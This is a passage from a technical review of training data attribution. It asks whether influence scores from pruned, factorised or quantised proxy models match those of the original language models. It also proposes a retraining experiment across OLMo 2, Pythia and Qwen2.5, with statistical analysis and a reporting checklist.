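The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence of fidelity. For Llama-3.2-3B, training on the CACTUS selection led to one fewer correct answer than training on the dense model's selection, but training on random data led to only seven fewer. The ALPS selection shares more than half of its examples with the dense selection, yet training on it led to 18 fewer correct answers than training on random data. The SparseGPT selection led to 31 fewer than random data.

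Higher overlap doesn't mean higher accuracy on Llama-2-7B either. SparseGPT has the lowest overlap of the three pruning methods but the highest accuracy, beating CACTUS by one question. SparseGPT retains 67% of the dense selection's gain over random data, CACTUS 63% and ALPS 23%, although ALPS and SparseGPT have almost equal rank correlations.

### How large a difference the test can detect

With 1,080 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the share of such questions is $d$ and the models' accuracies are similar, the standard error of the difference is about

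$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{1080}}$$

If $d$ is 20%, the standard error is 1.4 points. The dense selection beats random data by 0.65 points on Llama-3.2-3B, less than half a standard error, and by 2.78 points on Llama-2-7B, about two standard errors. Variation between training runs would add to this error, but its size is unknown because Makni and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for each selection.

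Two selections made with the original model give a rough idea of this variation. Makni and colleagues got 41.30% accuracy when they trained on the subset that Xia and colleagues had released for the 7B model, and 42.59% with their own reproduction of the dense selection, a difference of 14 questions. The result for the CACTUS selection differs from that of the reproduction by 11 questions, so the test can't distinguish the effect of an imperfect proxy from the effect of repeating the selection with the original model.

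More test questions and repeated training runs would reduce the noise, but similar accuracy wouldn't show that the influence scores match, because a model can learn the same thing from different examples. Nearly half of the examples in the CACTUS selection for Llama-3.2-3B are absent from the dense selection, yet the measured accuracies are almost equal.

### Useful selections despite low score agreement

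IProX proxies selected useful data in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but in Makni and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, the average correlation between the proxies' TracIn rankings and the dense model's never exceeded 0.08.

If the two models' scores have a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the proxy's top 5% of examples exceed the pool's average target score by $r$ times as much as the target's own top 5% do. With $r=0.08$, the proxy's selection would keep only 8% of that advantage in target score and would be little better than random. The conflict implies that either the agreement was much higher in Chen and colleagues' experiments or the accuracy of the fine-tuned model depends little on the target's exact scores.

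The experiments differ in several ways that could have made agreement higher:

- **Model.** Chen and colleagues didn't use Llama-3.2-1B as a target, and Makni and colleagues measured the complete IProX method on no other model. They did measure its first stage on Qwen3-4B, one of Chen and colleagues' targets. The TracIn correlations there were much higher, reaching 0.545 at 30% compression, even without the alignment stage. A direction shared by most gradients could account for some of this agreement, as discussed earlier.
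- **Calibration data.** Chen and colleagues calibrated on the pool they wanted to score. Makni and colleagues also took the first stage's calibration text from the same collection as their source examples, so a mismatch between the two is unlikely to explain the low agreement.
- **Warm-up.** Chen and colleagues' targets had already trained on some of Dolly before compression. This might make their gradients easier to preserve, but neither paper tests it.
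- **Gradient parameters.** Chen and colleagues compute scores from the gradients that IProX aligns, those of the two low-rank factors, and not from the full-matrix gradients that Makni and colleagues compare.
- **Scoring rule.** Chen and colleagues score examples against an average query gradient, so errors on individual queries partly cancel. They also use cosines, which removes errors in the gradients' lengths. Makni and colleagues rank examples by inner products for one query at a time.

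The scoring rule and warm-up probably matter a lot. In Makni and colleagues' own selection test, which averages query gradients and uses warmed-up adapters, half-pruned Llama-3.2-3B had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the dense model. In their test with single queries and no warm-up, half-pruned Llama-3.2-1B had a correlation of 0.252. The models differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either factor.

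A proxy could also select useful data without closely matching the target's scores if it picks the right type of data. Chen and colleagues found the largest differences between selection methods on TyDiQA, and suggest that this is because Dolly and TyDiQA both contain open-domain question answering. A proxy might therefore improve accuracy by giving high scores to question-answering examples, even if it doesn't rank individual examples as the target does. Selecting at random from Dolly's question-answering examples would test this explanation.

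Chen and colleagues could also measure the agreement directly by calculating how much the selections overlap. This would require no further training, because they have already scored the same pool with both the targets and the proxies.

### Selecting data for another model family

Xia and colleagues found that selections transferred between model families, and *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) reports a similar result. Data chosen with gradients from Qwen1.5-1.8B improved two larger Qwen models as well as ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B. The paper's method, GrADS, appears to select examples by the size of their gradients in the embedding and output layers, not by their influence on particular queries, so the result is only indirect evidence that influence scores transfer.

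A test on reasoning data was less successful. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They then looked for MATH500 benchmark questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, or the reverse, and used EK-FAC to estimate how much each LIMO example contributed to the correct and incorrect answers.

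They used these scores to remove data in three ways. One removed the 20% of examples that contributed least to the correct answers, another removed the 10% that contributed most to the incorrect answers, and a combined rule removed 10% using both criteria. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the remaining data. The table shows percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, averaged over eight sampled answers per problem. RDS+ selects examples by their similarity to the test questions in a model's internal representation, and Mid-PPL keeps examples of moderate perplexity.

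| Data removed | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: OlympiadBench | Llama: AMC23 | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: OlympiadBench | Qwen: AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, combined rule | 81.13 | 8.80 | 11.56 | 95.67 | 46.35 | 57.81 |
| 10%, incorrect answers | 78.78 | 7.98 | 10.94 | 95.84 | 46.43 | 57.19 |
| 20%, correct answers | 79.22 | 6.91 | 7.19 | 95.66 | 46.37 | 60.00 |
| 10%, RDS+ | 80.15 | 8.80 | 8.13 | 95.66 | 46.69 | 60.94 |
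| 10%, Mid-PPL | 80.52 | 7.96 | 7.81 | 95.71 | 46.19 | 61.25 |
| 10%, random | 78.39 | 8.65 | 10.94 | 95.75 | 45.96 | 57.81 |
| None | 77.22 | 6.85 | 8.13 | 95.76 | 46.87 | 54.69 |

On the Llama model, the combined rule matched or beat every alternative on all three benchmarks. Its clearest advantage over random removal was 2.7 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, its advantage was two more correct answers out of 320 samples. The other two influence-based rules were not consistently better than random removal.

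On the Qwen model, the best method varied by benchmark. The combined rule was slightly worse than random removal on GSM8K, slightly better on OlympiadBench and equal on AMC23. Humane and colleagues call the transfer between model families inconclusive. They trained once per setting and used MATH500 both to calculate influence and to choose the best checkpoint, so small differences in either half of the table could be noise.

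These results don't necessarily contradict those of Xia and colleagues, because the selection problems are so different. Choosing 5% of a varied pool can succeed if two models' scores identify the same broad kinds of example as useful. Removing 10% of a small set of similar mathematics problems requires the scores to match on finer distinctions. The scores were also closely tied to the Llama model, because the queries were questions on which that model's answers had changed.

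The experiment also lacks a comparison with scores from the Qwen model itself. The LIMO data had already been filtered for problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could not solve, and that model answered 95.4% of GSM8K correctly before any fine-tuning. Selecting data with its own influence scores might therefore not have improved the results either, which would leave no gain for the Llama scores to reproduce.

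## An experiment to test fidelity across model families

Makni and colleagues measured how closely influence scores from compressed models agree with those from the original models, and Zhang and colleagues tested other kinds of proxy by retraining the target models. No published study appears to have done both with compressed proxies. The experiment proposed below would measure score agreement and run the retraining test on the same models.

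### Targets and proxies

| Factor | Values | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | OLMo 2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 | Different families at the same size, with the same compression and estimator |
| Size | About 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters | Two targets in one family |
| Kind of compression | Pruning, low-rank factorisation, quantisation | Proxies of one target with the same rise in loss |
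| Compression level | Pruning: 30%, 50%, 70%. Low-rank: 10%, 30%, 50%. Quantisation: 8, 4 and 3 bits per weight | Proxies of one target with the same kind of compression |
| Estimator | TracIn, curvature-weighted | Two sets of scores from the same gradients |

The experiment has six targets, two sizes from each of three model families. Each target is a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on the same 1,000 texts. They then compress the fine-tuned checkpoint in three ways, at three levels each, to make nine proxies per target, or 54 in all. With two estimators, this gives 108 sets of proxy scores to compare with the targets' own.

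The three kinds of compression should use similar objectives. Otherwise, a difference between pruning and quantisation might come from the objectives rather than the format. CACTUS and IPSVD both minimise the curvature-weighted error, and Makni and colleagues describe a quantisation method, YAQA, that also takes backpropagated gradients into account. All three kinds should use the same calibration texts, which should exclude all source examples and queries.

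The levels differ between kinds of compression because removing the same share of parameters can do very different amounts of damage. At 30% compression of Qwen3-4B, CACTUS pruning raised C4 perplexity from 19.85 to 20.21, while IPSVD raised it to 37.79. Comparing kinds at the same rise in loss is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same compression level. Comparing families both ways would show whether one family's scores stay closer to the original model's after compression, or whether its models are just easier to compress.

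### Which families have public training data

Few developers publish enough for others to reproduce their pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of 41 model releases, found that all 14 open-source releases met its criteria for replicable data and access to training code. None of the 27 releases with only open weights met either criterion.

Pythia and OLMo 2 are the best starting points. Pythia has 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists similar releases for all the Olmo models, plus training logs. Both families have a model with about 7 billion parameters, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) has already used the two side by side. The smaller models should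 be matched by the number of parameters in their linear layers, which makes Pythia-1.4B a closer match for OLMo 2 1B than Pythia-1B is. OLMo 2 1B has about 1.07 billion such parameters, based on Heo and colleagues' storage figures.

It is harder to find a third fully open family with both sizes:

- Olmo 3 has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. Ai2 (2025), their developer, says it has released their 5.9-trillion-token training set in full.
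- Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), but four of every five layers are recurrent instead of using full attention.
- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its datasets, code and major checkpoints, and includes an 8-billion-parameter model, but it is multimodal.
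- *Instella* (2025) has only 3-billion-parameter models, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token.

Qwen2.5 is a reasonable third family even though its pretraining data is not public, because every source example in the experiment comes from fine-tuning. But nobody can check whether that pretraining data includes similar texts. Olmicro would be a good additional test at 1.4 billion parameters, but it has the same developer as OLMo 2, so it is not a fully independent family.

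### The retraining runs

The researchers draw 100 random halves of the 1,000 texts. For each target, they fine-tune the original pretrained model on each half, for 600 runs in total. They use the same halves for every target so that differences between families don't come from different draws. They choose the learning rate once per target and keep it fixed.

The same retraining runs can be used to test every proxy, because the outcomes in the linear datamodeling score (LDS) depend only on the target and the subset, while the proxy supplies the predictions. Adding another compression method or estimator therefore requires new gradients but no retraining. Separate runs for each of the 54 proxies would total 5,400. Heo and colleagues reused runs this way on GPT-2, evaluating all their methods on 100 subsets whose retraining losses another project had already published.

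Fine-tuning on so little text takes little compute. If each text has about 512 tokens, three epochs on 500 texts process about 770,000 tokens, and the 300 runs at the larger size process 230 million. The main pretraining stage of OLMo 2 7B used about 4 trillion tokens, so the 300 runs together take about 1/17,000 of the compute needed to pretrain one such model. At six operations per parameter per token, they take roughly $10^{19}$ operations, or seven hours on a chip that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, plus the time to load the models. A pretraining version of the experiment would instead need 100 pretraining runs for every target.

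More runs are also practical. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples. Heo and colleagues call retraining prohibitive for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but their models were fine-tuned on a full instruction mixture.

A further 168 runs would answer questions that the random halves cannot:

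- 120 runs repeat 20 of the subsets for each target with a new seed. They measure how much of the variation in outcomes is training noise.
- 18 runs fine-tune each target three more times on all 1,000 texts. They show how much the target's own scores change between seeds.
- 30 runs leave out one planted behaviour at a time, as explained below.

The results would apply only to fine-tuning data. Researchers could run a limited test on pretraining data by restarting from a public intermediate checkpoint and training for a few hundred steps on different halves of the next stretch of data. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists suitable Olmo 3 checkpoints for both sizes, from step 0 to the end of the first training stage.

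The shared runs also don't measure selection utility. Every proxy selects different data, so testing all 54 would take at least 54 more runs per estimator, and several times that with repeated seeds.

### Source examples and queries

Some of the 1,000 texts should teach the model something it could not have learned elsewhere. With only ordinary text, nobody would know the right sources, so the experiment could not show whether a proxy finds them.

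| Source examples | Number | Matching queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 300 | 25 held-out passages |
| Instructions with answers | 300 | 25 benchmark questions |
| Statements of 25 invented facts, four per fact | 100 | 25 questions, one per fact |
| Texts about the same invented people and places that don't state the facts | 100 | – |
| Examples of five unwanted behaviours, 20 per behaviour | 100 | 25 prompts, five per behaviour |
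| Texts on the same subjects with normal behaviour | 100 | – |

The unwanted behaviours should be easy to recognise but harmless, such as recommending a made-up brand whenever a user asks about sleep. The query's loss is the loss on the unwanted answer. Invented facts stand in for the rare facts that a model learns from only a few documents. Compression may erase such memorised examples.

Without the texts that lack the fact or behaviour, a method could find the sources by matching words. In earlier fact-tracing tests, word matching and similarity of internal representations often beat attribution methods. *DATE-LM* (2025), an attribution benchmark for language models, explains this by the words that the questions and sources shared. In its own factual test, attribution methods did better, and retraining without the examples they identified changed the model's factual predictions the most.

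Random halves test the facts well, because about six of the 100 subsets omit all four statements of a given fact. They are a weak test of the behaviours, since a typical half keeps about 10 of the 20 examples, which may be enough to teach the behaviour every time. The 30 extra runs remove all 20 examples to check whether the behaviour disappears. If it doesn't, the model learned it from something other than the planted examples.

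The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the corpus at a time. The same approach could help show why a proxy misses a source. For example, researchers could repeat this experiment with one statement per fact instead of four.

### Controls for the models

In Makni and colleagues' tables, the dense model's agreement with itself is always 1 because they compare one set of scores with itself. This experiment would instead estimate both noise ceilings by scoring the target again, first with new curvature samples and random projections, and then with the extra fine-tuning seeds.

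The researchers could even avoid projection. With 1,000 source examples, 100 queries and 512 tokens per text, they can compute exact TracIn scores for a 7-billion-parameter model from the inputs and backpropagated gradients at each token. Once the gradients are available, this takes about $1.3\times10^{17}$ operations, or five to six minutes on the chip assumed above, if they process one layer at a time to save memory. They should also calculate curvature-weighted scores twice, once with the target's curvature and once with the proxy's.

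Comparing each compressed proxy with a sibling proxy, a smaller model from the same family, that uses equal compute shows whether compression is worthwhile. Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B have slightly fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter target after 50% low-rank compression. OLMo 2 has no model of that size, but averaging the scores of several fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B would bring the compute to the same level. The smaller OLMo 2 target has no smaller sibling among the four sizes that Heo and colleagues used, so this control would cover only five targets. A proxy made by unstructured pruning usually runs no faster than the target, so it should be compared with the target itself.

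The distilled proxy should start from the same pretrained weights as the sibling and train on the same 1,000 texts, but learn to imitate the target's outputs. Any difference between the two then comes from distillation.

Two controls need no additional model. The first ranks examples by the length of their gradients in the proxy, which gives every query the same list. If the proxy's scores agree with the target's no better than this list does, the proxy probably preserves little about individual queries. The second control uses random scores. If their agreement with the target or their LDS consistently differed from zero, there would be an error in the code or the analysis.

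### AirRep and other text-based baselines

A compressed proxy should also beat methods that never compute the target's gradients. TF-IDF compares texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. Text-embedding models, such as the 30-million-parameter GTE-Small, compare texts by meaning. Sun and colleagues' method, AirRep, trains GTE-Small to predict influence.

AirRep learned from the held-out losses of a small language model fine-tuned on many random subsets of data. For each held-out example, it learned to give a higher score to whichever of two subsets had led to the lower loss. It represents each text by 384 numbers and weights the texts in a subset by how strongly they relate to the query. The table gives the LDS of several methods on fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. FLAN is a collection of standard language tasks, SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe responses, and the average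 also includes two other datasets.

| Method | FLAN | SafeRLHF | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| LoGRA, 18,432 numbers per text | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
| GTE-Small | 0.009 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

How well the simple baselines perform depends heavily on the data. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small predicts the results of retraining as well as LoGRA does, but on FLAN it is close to chance. A proxy tested only on safety data could therefore get a decent LDS from the topic of the texts alone. Reporting LDS separately for each type of query would reveal this.

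AirRep is a stronger baseline. Sun and colleagues trained it only on outcomes from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but found it comparable to the best gradient-based methods on targets of up to 7 billion parameters. Much of its advantage comes from weighting the texts within a subset, which a sum of fixed scores cannot do. A version without this weighting averaged 0.198, only slightly above LoGRA. The experiment should include both versions, and neither may be trained on the 600 runs used for testing. AirRep may also have an advantage on Qwen2.5, because it was trained on outcomes from a model in that family.

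### Uncertainty and the number of families

With 100 subsets, the LDS of unrelated scores on one query has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{99}\approx0.10$, compared with 0.03 for a rank correlation over 1,000 source examples.

Averaging over 100 queries doesn't reduce the LDS error to 0.01, because all the queries share the same retrained models. If one run happens to end with a better model than usual, its loss may be lower on most queries at once. If the errors on two queries have an average correlation of $c$, the standard error of the average over $Q$ queries is

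$$0.10\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(Q-1)c}{Q}}$$

With $c=0.2$ and 100 queries, this is 0.046, and getting below 0.045 would require more subsets, however many queries are added. Heo and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling the subsets 1,000 times and recomputing the average LDS each time, which accounts for this dependence. Each resample should use the same subsets for the target and all its proxies, so that noise in the outcomes partly cancels when comparing them.

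Even then, it is hard to show that two models predict retraining equally well. If both LDS values are small and the two sets of predictions have a correlation of $r$, the difference in LDS on one query has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2(1-r)/100}$. This is 0.045 for $r=0.9$ and 0.12 for $r=0.25$. Averaging over 100 queries with $c=0.2$ reduces these to 0.02 and 0.06. A target LDS might be only 0.17, so if the proxy's predictions agree poorly with the target's, an experiment with 100 subsets could fail to detect that the proxy has lost half the target's predictive power. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as equal, for example that the proxy keeps at least 80% of the target's LDS, and add subsets until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Four times as many subsets would halve the standard errors.

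The experiment needs to test many families to support a claim about model families in general. All the queries on Pythia share Pythia's architecture, tokeniser and training data, so adding queries only makes the result for Pythia more precise. If the average rank correlations for three families were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and we treated the families as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average across all families would run from 0.73 to 0.97. If the correlations were instead 0.25, 0.60 and 0.93, a spread similar to the one between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B at 50% pruning, the interval would include every value from 0 to 1.

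Testing three families can disprove a universal claim or show that a result isn't confined to one family, but it can't establish what is typical. If two compression methods were equally good, one would still beat the other in all three families a quarter of the time by chance. With six families, that probability falls to about 3%. Three families also can't show which feature causes a difference, because they differ in many ways at once.

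### How to read the results

If the target's scores change greatly between seeds, we can learn little about compression from low agreement with a proxy. When the target's scores are consistent enough across seeds, the main combinations are as follows.

| Agreement with the target's scores | Prediction of the target's retraining | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | As good as the target's | The proxy can replace the target for similar models and fine-tuning data. If text similarity predicts as well, neither model's gradients are worth computing for this purpose |
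| Near the ceiling | Worse | The models agree on a part of the scores that doesn't predict retraining, such as a direction shared by most gradients |
| Well below the ceiling | Worse | Compression has damaged the scores. A lower compression level or a sibling may do better |
| Well below the ceiling | As good | The proxy can predict retraining but can't show what the target's own scores are |
| Well below the ceiling | Better | The proxy's scores may be less noisy, but with 108 comparisons a few such results will occur by chance |

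The second row is possible under the bound on correlations given earlier, though it may seem unlikely. If the target's LDS is 0.17 and the two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.95, the proxy's LDS can be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.47.

The most important case would be a proxy whose scores agree poorly with the original model's but predict equally well, because it would show that score agreement is the wrong test for some uses. Heo and colleagues provide evidence that agreement and prediction quality usually rise together. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, the correlation with LDS was 0.84 for average rank agreement with EK-FAC and 0.95 for a measure of agreement on the top 20 examples. But 25 of those configurations compressed the gradients of one model, and the other three were uncompressed references. The errors of a compressed or separately trained model might behave differently,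 and the 54 proxies would test this.

When the two sets of scores disagree but predict equally well, each contains information that the other lacks. If both have an LDS of $a$ and their predictions have a correlation of $r$, the sum of the standardised predictions has a correlation of about $a\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$ with the outcome. With $a=0.17$ and $r=0.25$, this is 0.22. Someone who wants to predict retraining should therefore combine the scores if they have enough compute for both.

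This doesn't tell an investigator which list of documents to believe. One way to find out is to take a query, remove the examples that only the target ranks in its top 50, and retrain with five seeds. The researchers then repeat this with an equal number of examples that only the proxy ranks there, and compare how much the query's loss rises:

- If both removals raise the loss more than removing random examples does, each model has found real influences that the other missed.
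- If only the target's examples matter, the proxy's LDS probably comes from broad features such as subject or format.
- If only the proxy's examples matter, the target's scores are a poor reference for that query.

The planted sources provide a second test of fidelity without more runs. A proxy that identifies the 20 planted examples behind a behaviour may still be useful for investigating strong, distinctive effects, even if its scores differ from the target's on ordinary text. But a proxy is unsuitable for tracing unwanted behaviour if it ranks the planted examples below similar harmless texts, however well it predicts the results of retraining on ordinary text.

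### A checklist for using a proxy now

Most people who use a proxy can't run this experiment, but they can report enough for others to judge the result:

- Name the exact target checkpoint and proxy, the compression method and level, the calibration data, and the rise in loss.
- Describe the estimator, including the layers and checkpoints it covers, the damping, which model supplied the curvature, and the size of any random projection.
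- State whether the scores are meant to explain one checkpoint, predict retraining or select data, and report the measure that fits that purpose.
- Score a random sample of about 1,000 source examples with the target as well. Report rank correlation and top-5% overlap for each type of query, with the spread between queries and the agreement for mismatched queries.
- Give the target's agreement with itself after changing the projection, the curvature sample and, where possible, the fine-tuning seed.
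- Include gradient length, a text-similarity method and random scores or random selection as baselines.
- For retraining tests, give the number of subsets and seeds, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling subsets.
- Report the total cost, including building the proxy, next to the cost of scoring with the target.
- Before naming a document as the source of a behaviour, rescore the proxy's top candidates with the target. If the claim has serious consequences, retrain without the document. Rescoring can't recover sources that the proxy left off the list, so use a longer list when the measured overlap is low.
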